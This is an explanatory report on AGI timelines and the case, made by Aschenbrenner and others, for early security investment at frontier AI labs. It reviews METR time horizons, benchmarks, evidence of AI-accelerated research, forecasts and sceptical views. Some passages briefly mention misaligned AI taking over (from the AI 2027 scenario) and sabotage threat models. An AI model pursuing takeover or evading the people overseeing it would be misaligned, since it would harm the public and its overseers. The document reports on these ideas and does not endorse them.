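# AGI Timelines and the Case for Urgent Security Investment at Frontier AI Labs

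## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that skilled people do. The companies closest to building it are the frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose AI models are among the most capable. Since 2024, several researchers have argued that these labs should invest heavily in security before AGI exists, because they may have no time to do so afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and warned that the labs had barely begun the years of work needed to protect it from a determined state.

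A thief at a frontier lab would look for model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model without repeating the years of work behind it. Algorithmic insights, which Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, are the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, such as a rule for how much data to use with a model of a given size. They are harder to protect than a file because researchers remember them and can explain the gist of one in conversation.

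Authors differ in what they count as AGI. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of the essays, takes Aschenbrenner to mean AI that automates complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Aschenbrenner described a "drop-in remote worker" to Dwarkesh Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast episode released with the essays, meaning software that joins calls, takes on a project, writes a draft, asks for comments and revises. Both descriptions are close to the definition above.

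Aschenbrenner used "situational awareness" in the title of his essays to mean people's grasp of how fast AI is moving, which he thought only a few hundred people had. The title can mislead because AI safety researchers already used the phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested.

### Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian. He then joined the FTX Future Fund, a charity that disappeared when its parent cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022 (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*). In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team. Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend, and the team's task was to do this for systems far more capable than the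 people overseeing them.

At OpenAI he wrote a memo on the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign theft of weights or algorithmic secrets. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* (2024) gives his version of what followed. Colleagues and some leaders mostly found the memo helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident at the company, he sent it to a couple of board members. Human resources then gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the immediate cause was a different document, on preparing for AGI, that he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028, although he says the company had already made a similar timetable public. He also says OpenAI told him that the memo was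 why it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

OpenAI gives a different account. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the dismissal, that the company had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois later said that the company appreciated the security concerns he had raised, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

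Her statement appears in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report about a breach in early 2023. A hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another state, so they saw no threat to national security, and they did not report the breach to the FBI. The Times reports that Aschenbrenner wrote to the board after this breach. But CryptoSlate quotes Bourgeois as saying that OpenAI had dealt with the incident, and told its board about it, before he joined. That is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's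 account, in which the incident came weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee. Either someone has the order of events wrong or there were two incidents. Outsiders cannot settle why OpenAI fired him, and the argument in his essays does not depend on the answer, though the dispute does bear on how a lab treats staff who complain about its security.

The essays came out two months after the dismissal. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) cautioned that much of the 50,000-word work was speculation and projection, but found it a useful synthesis of conversations already going on in Silicon Valley. An AI governance specialist similarly told Goldman that the ideas were common wisdom inside the labs and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund at the same time as the essays, also called Situational Awareness, to invest in companies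 that would profit from AI. Some former colleagues think he turned safety worries into a sales pitch, but his friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks he is betting his own money on what he believes.

The fund's results are a poor test of the argument, because a bet made with borrowed money can fail even when the forecast behind it is right. The fund grew to $45 billion in capital, according to Fortune (2026), while borrowing three to four dollars for each dollar of its own, and a slump in AI stocks in July 2026 nearly destroyed it. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports a 65% loss for the third quarter, though the fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September. The forecast in that letter, dated 24 November 2026, is more informative. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable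 than the best humans in almost every field, will arrive in 2028. In 2024 he had expected AGI around 2027 and perhaps a year of very fast progress after it, so his dates have hardly moved.

### The premises

*Situational Awareness*' chapter *Lock Down the Labs* contains the security argument. Without the rhetoric, it comes to this:

1. AGI may come within a few years. Aschenbrenner based this on past growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms.
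2. It would be of decisive value. AGI could do AI research itself, and Aschenbrenner (2024) supposed that hundreds of millions of copies might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. A lead of months could then decide a military contest.
3. States will try to steal it. US prosecutors had recently charged a Chinese national with taking AI code from Google, which he got out by pasting it into a notes application and saving the notes as PDFs. Aschenbrenner expected far larger operations once governments understood what AGI was worth.
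4. Adequate protection takes years to build. It calls for new hardware, a different design of computing cluster and repeated rounds of testing and repair.
5. The labs are far below that standard. Google DeepMind, in his view perhaps the best protected, placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 would give some chance against the most capable states.
6. Competition keeps the labs from fixing this alone. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for the sake of security loses ground to rivals that do not.
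7. Therefore the work must begin now, and with the government's help.

The conclusion depends on comparing the time until AGI arrives, *T*, with the lead time, *L*, which is how long it takes to build a protection and get it working. A lab that starts today is ready in time only if *L* ≤ *T*, and a lab that waits *d* years needs *L* + *d* ≤ *T*. If *L* is four years, a lab that starts at the end of 2026 finishes at the end of 2030 and is too late if AGI comes before then. If it waits two more years to start, it is also too late if AGI comes in 2031 or 2032.

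A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, best given as a probability for each year. Nobody knows *T*, so the argument needs only a fair chance that *T* is short. Aschenbrenner makes this point when he asks whether AGI in three or four years is "a real possibility". His date of 2027 could be wrong without weakening the conclusion much. The argument depends more on the claim about lead time. If good security took six months, a lab could wait until AGI was plainly close, even on a short timeline, whereas if it took ten years, even people who expect AGI in the late 2030s would have reason to start soon.

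The argument requires the claims about value and threat to both be true, and it also assumes, without stating it, that a rival would need theft to catch up. If China could match American labs through its own research, or by training its models on the outputs of American models, guarding the weights would do less to preserve a lead. Security could still keep the weights from terrorists and smaller states, which Aschenbrenner gives as a separate reason for it.

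The case for starting now doesn't depend on the claim about competition, because a lab with no rivals would still face the lead time. Competition instead supports the call for outside pressure, through rules that bind every lab at once. Aschenbrenner wants more than rules because, he says, only a state can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on an intelligence agency's knowledge of how other states attack. A security expert he does not name told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority, and that getting the risk down to single digits would need something like a government project. Aschenbrenner relies on this estimate a good deal in the chapter, though it comes from one anonymous expert and he doesn't show how it was reached.

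Weights need the strongest protection by the time AGI exists, but algorithmic insights need it earlier, while researchers are still working them out. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that the damage would be irreversible. That period ended in June 2026. If he was right, it is too late to protect those breakthroughs, but the labs can still protect whatever they discover next.

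Aschenbrenner also responds to the complaint that security would slow American labs down. He argues that keeping an edge at 90% of full speed is better than going at full speed and having everything stolen. This compares only the extremes. Real measures stop some thefts and miss others, so the useful comparison is between how much a measure slows progress and how much leakage it prevents. He is more convincing when he says that labs will lose less research time if they tighten security in stages than if a government imposes it all at once in a crisis. To those who expect the United States to stay ahead despite some leaks, he answers that the size of the lead matters, because a lead of one or two months, unlike one of a year or two, would leave too little time to make superintelligence safe.

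That last reply ties security to alignment, where people make an argument of the same form. They argue that AGI may come soon, that a badly aligned one could do enormous harm, that the methods for aligning it will take years to develop, and that labs in a race will not wait for them. In this version, the harm comes from the model itself rather than from a thief. The lead time is also much harder to estimate, because alignment is an unsolved research problem. Engineers can describe a guarded data centre that is air-gapped (physically disconnected from outside networks) and roughly estimate how long it would take to build. Current training relies on people judging a model's answers, and this may stop working once people can no longer follow those answers. The same argument applies to government, where the slow steps are passing laws, hiring experts and clearing staff to handle secrets. An administration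 that starts these after AGI arrives will have to improvise.

### The comparison with Szilard

Near the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner recounts the story of the physicist Leo Szilard, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In 1939 and 1940 Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, for fear that German scientists would use the results. Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy had no place in physics. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. His figures suggested that it would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard asked him to keep the result quiet, and Fermi lost his temper but agreed. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured the same property incorrectly and, with no published figure to check against, concluded that graphite was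 useless. The German project turned to heavy water instead, and Aschenbrenner blames that choice for the project's failure.

The story shows that a single technical result can be worth guarding years before anyone has a weapon, and that scientists used to openness can learn to hold back. This supports Aschenbrenner's concern with algorithmic insights, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of his case. Szilard asked people not to publish, and the leading labs, as Aschenbrenner notes, have already stopped publishing their advances. He now wants them to defend against spies, and the American bomb project is a discouraging precedent for that, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union despite military security. Fermi's silence also mattered partly by luck, since it would have achieved little if Bothe had measured correctly. And Fermi had only one set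 of measurements to withhold, whereas Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands of people at the labs have access to the most important secrets. He thinks only dozens need the details of any one breakthrough. Restricting access to them would make the task easier, but still much harder than persuading one man.

### Later versions

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a national superintelligence project into the mainstream. He had admitted he lacked the background to say what security for AGI would require. Gladstone's team spent 12 months on that question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, former state hackers and executives of firms that build data centres. They also asked how such a project could fail.

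Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027* with colleagues in April 2025. It presents the argument as a story. China's theft of an American model is one episode, but the emphasis has shifted to the dangers of the race between the two countries. As Luisa Rodriguez summarised it when she interviewed Kokotajlo that September, the race speeds up the path to superintelligence and could end with misaligned AI taking over. If that happened, it would hardly matter which country was ahead.

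Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang disputed the goal itself in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argued that a state reaching for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that states should deter one another from trying. They still wanted strong protection for model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that sabotage would be enough to cause a catastrophe even if nobody stole anything. It also argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow a lab's work, including its safety research, a drawback that Aschenbrenner plays down.

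The research institute RAND has since offered a version of the argument that depends less on a specific date. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open because much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. On this view, preparation is like insurance, but its value still depends on how likely AGI is to arrive soon.

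## What evidence suggests that human-level AI is near?

Aschenbrenner reached his date of 2027 by counting "OOMs," or orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. He measured how much the inputs to AI had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2023, and assumed similar growth over another four years. He concluded that a second jump of that size would produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and argued that this forecast only required existing trends to continue.

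### Counting orders of magnitude

The first input is computing power. Training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations and training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Aschenbrenner put the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Most of it came from companies spending more to buy far more chips. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for 15 years, whereas chips improved by only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade even in the best years of Moore's Law.

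The second input is the efficiency of algorithms. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power has the same effect as a machine ten times larger, so he combined the two inputs into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. In image recognition, where researchers published their methods, the computing power needed for a given result fell by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

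His sums come out as follows:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, headline figure 5 |

Gains of 3 OOMs in computing power (1,000 times) and 2 in efficiency (100 times) multiply to 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times. That is more than his own trends imply, since half an OOM a year from each input gives only 4 OOMs, or 10,000 times, in four years. To reach 5, he needs either a fifth year of growth or the larger of the two computing clusters he considered, which would cost $100 billion or more. He could defend the fifth year because OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022.

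Aschenbrenner called the third input "unhobbling". A newly trained model has abilities that users cannot easily access, and developers can make them easier to use by training the model on human feedback, letting it reason in writing before it answers, or giving it tools. He expected such changes to turn chatbots into agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. He left these changes out of his graph of effective compute, so their effect is in addition to the 5 orders of magnitude.

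These projections cover only inputs, and don't show that 100,000 times more effective compute would be enough for human-level work. Aschenbrenner argued for that by analogy. GPT-2 was like a preschooler, GPT-3 like a child in elementary school and GPT-4 like a smart high-school student, so another jump of the same size might well give something like an expert colleague. The comparison was loose because GPT-4, as he acknowledged, was already much better than a high-school student at some tasks and unable to do others. He had good grounds for saying that models improve predictably with scale. OpenAI, for example, had found a steady trend in success on coding problems across six OOMs of computing power. But a steady trend on a test doesn't show how many more OOMs a model would need to do a researcher's job, and it could have been two or ten.

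He also wrote that the labs would plateau without a new approach, because they were running short of text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and a large crawl of the internet held only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He bet that the labs would get models to learn by practice, as a student works through textbook problems, and this has largely happened. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct result, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

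### How long a task can AI finish?

Timing how long people take to do tasks links AI progress to human work more directly. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on every task several times. The original study used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR now uses six.

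Agents succeed at most short tasks and at few long ones. METR therefore fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, and *a* and *b* are the constants that best fit the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* equals one half, which happens when ln *t* = *a*/*b*. The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and work out how long the horizon takes to double.

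A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. A model's success also varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the model with someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, who would be slower than an employee who knew the code.

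In March 2025 METR measured a horizon of about 50 minutes for the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its newest figures on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). If the seven-month trend had continued from March 2025, the horizon would have been about five hours in September 2026.

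Even people close to this work have been too cautious in their forecasts. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The latest result, about a 40-hour work week, is near the top of her January range.

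The exact lengths are less reliable than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still say in their full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the older analysis, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

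Doubling a task's length may not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Models needed little improvement to cross that range, so the trend over those years overstates their progress. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. The growth of the past 18 months happened in this upper range, which makes it more impressive than the earlier growth.

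The most serious doubt is about the kind of task METR uses. METR needs results that a computer can score, but it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

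Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar point using data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. By his reconstruction, METR's trend implied that on 1 September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, since Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from models' scores on other tests, and staff may give AI some requests that nobody could fulfil. But only a very large error could close that gap, and METR's horizons are best read as a measure of clean, checkable technical work.

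### Wider tests and real jobs

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a broader range of abilities. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models that were tested on different ones. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, which was five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the earlier trend. At the old pace, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days. A single large gain could be a matter of timing. The index also doesn't mark human-level ability on its scale, so it is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how far it is from human level.

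*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to testing for Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker". It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. This rise over 13 months is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond tests with automatic scoring, because the projects are work that people buy.

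Clients would still reject most of Fable 5.2's freelance projects, and a freelance project is easier to hand over to an AI than a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

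Progress could be faster than all the trends so far suggest if AI speeds up AI research. Aschenbrenner expected automated AI research, in which AI does the work of building better AI, to turn AGI into superintelligence. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each improved AI helps build the next. The most detailed evidence that something like this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

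According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. For eleven weeks, it had people working inside Anthropic, with combined hours equal to roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

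The main public figure for this acceleration comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this very uncertain and thought that other factors had also contributed in late 2025.

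Outsiders cannot check much of the case. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's finding that nothing it saw would stop progress from accelerating further. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

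The access still gave METR the scores of newer, unreleased models, which rule out one reading of the public data. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's own estimates were not far from METR's. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, described as more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the total might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

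METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested one piece of this process in a small pilot. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured goal, and it compared two AI models, so it did not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

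A doubling of speed is also far from replacing human researchers. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that it could fully automate AI research. Anthropic may not be typical, since Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up.

### What forecasters expect

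In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems "could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. "Plausible" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. The forecast also combines full automation with a quite different outcome, in which teams work much faster but still need their people.

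In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, based on what it expects of future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company's mid-July models were past its early warning threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The two companies' forecasts deserve some weight because they see evidence that nobody else does, but also some suspicion because they benefit when investors believe that AGI is close.

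*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had AI take over all coding and go on to superintelligence within 2027. Its dates have since been revised in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

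In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He moved the date partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster. Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. The second change shows how much the forecast depends on judgment. Aschenbrenner's arithmetic, which uses orders of magnitude instead of hours, also lacks a step showing how much progress on its measure would be enough to reach the predicted capability.

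In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does. They now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, and to extrapolate the amount by which that speed-up exceeds 1. Suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months. They would work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. This method stays closer to real work, but forecasters still have to decide how large a speed-up amounts to full automation.

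METR's assessment then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their forecasts. Their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The milestone is narrower than AGI, since an AI might do all AI research without being able to run a hospital or argue a case in court, but they expect much more capable systems to follow.

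These forecasts share much of their evidence. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by the end of that year. Todd used Anthropic's data, Lifland and colleagues used METR's reading of Anthropic's data, and Anthropic's forecast presumably uses the same records. If Anthropic's benchmarks overstate its progress, all three forecasts are too early, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used different data.

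Surveys of researchers have given much later dates, though the best-known one dates back to autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the nearly identical question of when every occupation would become fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. Because the answer shifted by 69 years with the wording, these dates are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. But they do suggest that less than a year before Aschenbrenner published, many specialists thought AGI was decades away.

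In December 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Their definition requires an AI to pass as a person in a long conversation with judges, score highly on exams and programming problems, and have the robotic skill to assemble a model car. Because of the robotics requirement, AI might not meet the definition until years after it can do most office work. The survey and this Metaculus forecast both predate 2026.

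### The 2024 forecast in December 2026

Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would be able to do the work of a researcher or engineer by the end of 2027, which is almost 13 months away. Several of his earlier milestones are already due. He expected machines to "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026, and they did so on questions with checkable answers. He also expected models to master GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within one or two model generations. At the time, the best model scored about 60% and experts in each field scored about 80%. OpenAI's o3 passed the experts' score in the spring of 2025.

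The move from chatbots to agents also happened when he predicted. Agents barely existed when he described them in 2024, and the best ones now complete technical tasks that take people days. As he predicted, a shortage of data has not stopped progress. Outsiders cannot check his forecast that effective compute would grow by 5 orders of magnitude, because the labs no longer publish the efficiency gains that make up a large part of that growth. Reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress, so he may also have been right partly because of the "unhobbling" that he left out of his graph.

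AI research has accelerated earlier than he supposed. He expected AGI to arrive first and then speed up research, but METR estimates that AI is helping to double Anthropic's pace while the company still depends on its human researchers. If that estimate is right, the period between the first clear signs of acceleration and superintelligence has already begun.

The remote worker Aschenbrenner imagined is furthest behind, since the best model still fails on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The weakness in judgment that METR found in November also bears on his central claim, because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running. With a year to go, METR doubts that the latest model it tested can replace AI researchers, while *AI 2027* predicts that a model released in 2027 probably will.

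## Why do some researchers expect slower change?

People who doubt short timelines may mean that AI models will stop improving, that businesses will take decades to adopt capable models, or that automating AI research will not set off runaway progress. These claims have different consequences for a lab deciding when to start work on its security. If models stopped improving, AGI would come later and the lab would have more time. Slow adoption would delay AGI's economic effects but not necessarily AGI itself. Research bottlenecks would lengthen the period between AGI and superintelligence. Evidence for one claim may not support the others, since ordinary companies can earn little from AI while the labs' models keep improving.

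### Will models stop improving?

Kannegieter argued in detail in August 2024 that AGI by 2027 was unlikely. He thought all the obstacles could be overcome, but he expected this to take new tools and more time than Aschenbrenner allowed.

Kannegieter's central objection was that language models cannot reason. He argued that they reproduce patterns from their training text, so they fail on problems that the text does not cover. GPT-4 never got above 10% accuracy in arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. Models that had learned "A is B" could not work out that B is A. On the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of nonverbal puzzles, the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Kannegieter also doubted that letting a model reason in written steps would help, because it would still have to pick the right steps.

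Later results have weakened this objection considerably. Six weeks after his article, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. By December 2024, a preview of its successor, o3, had scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with far more computing power, according to the test's organisers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes leading models as ahead of human experts on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. It attributes this partly to models that explore and revise their reasoning in long chains of steps.

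A new proof is better evidence of a model's ability than a test score, because the model cannot have read it in training. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) also reports a claim by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents had no published proof to copy.

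Part of Kannegieter's objection about data has held up better. He cited an estimate that good public text might run out around 2028, and asked how developers could know whether examples they generated themselves resembled the real world. This has mattered little in mathematics and programming, because reinforcement learning there needs only answers that a computer can check. But he also pointed out that experts leave much of what they know unwritten, and that most tasks lack the clear win or loss that let Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learn Go by playing. Models are still weakest at this sort of work.

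He was also right that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, would persist. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October, the firm had found a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 but only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so high rates are avoidable.

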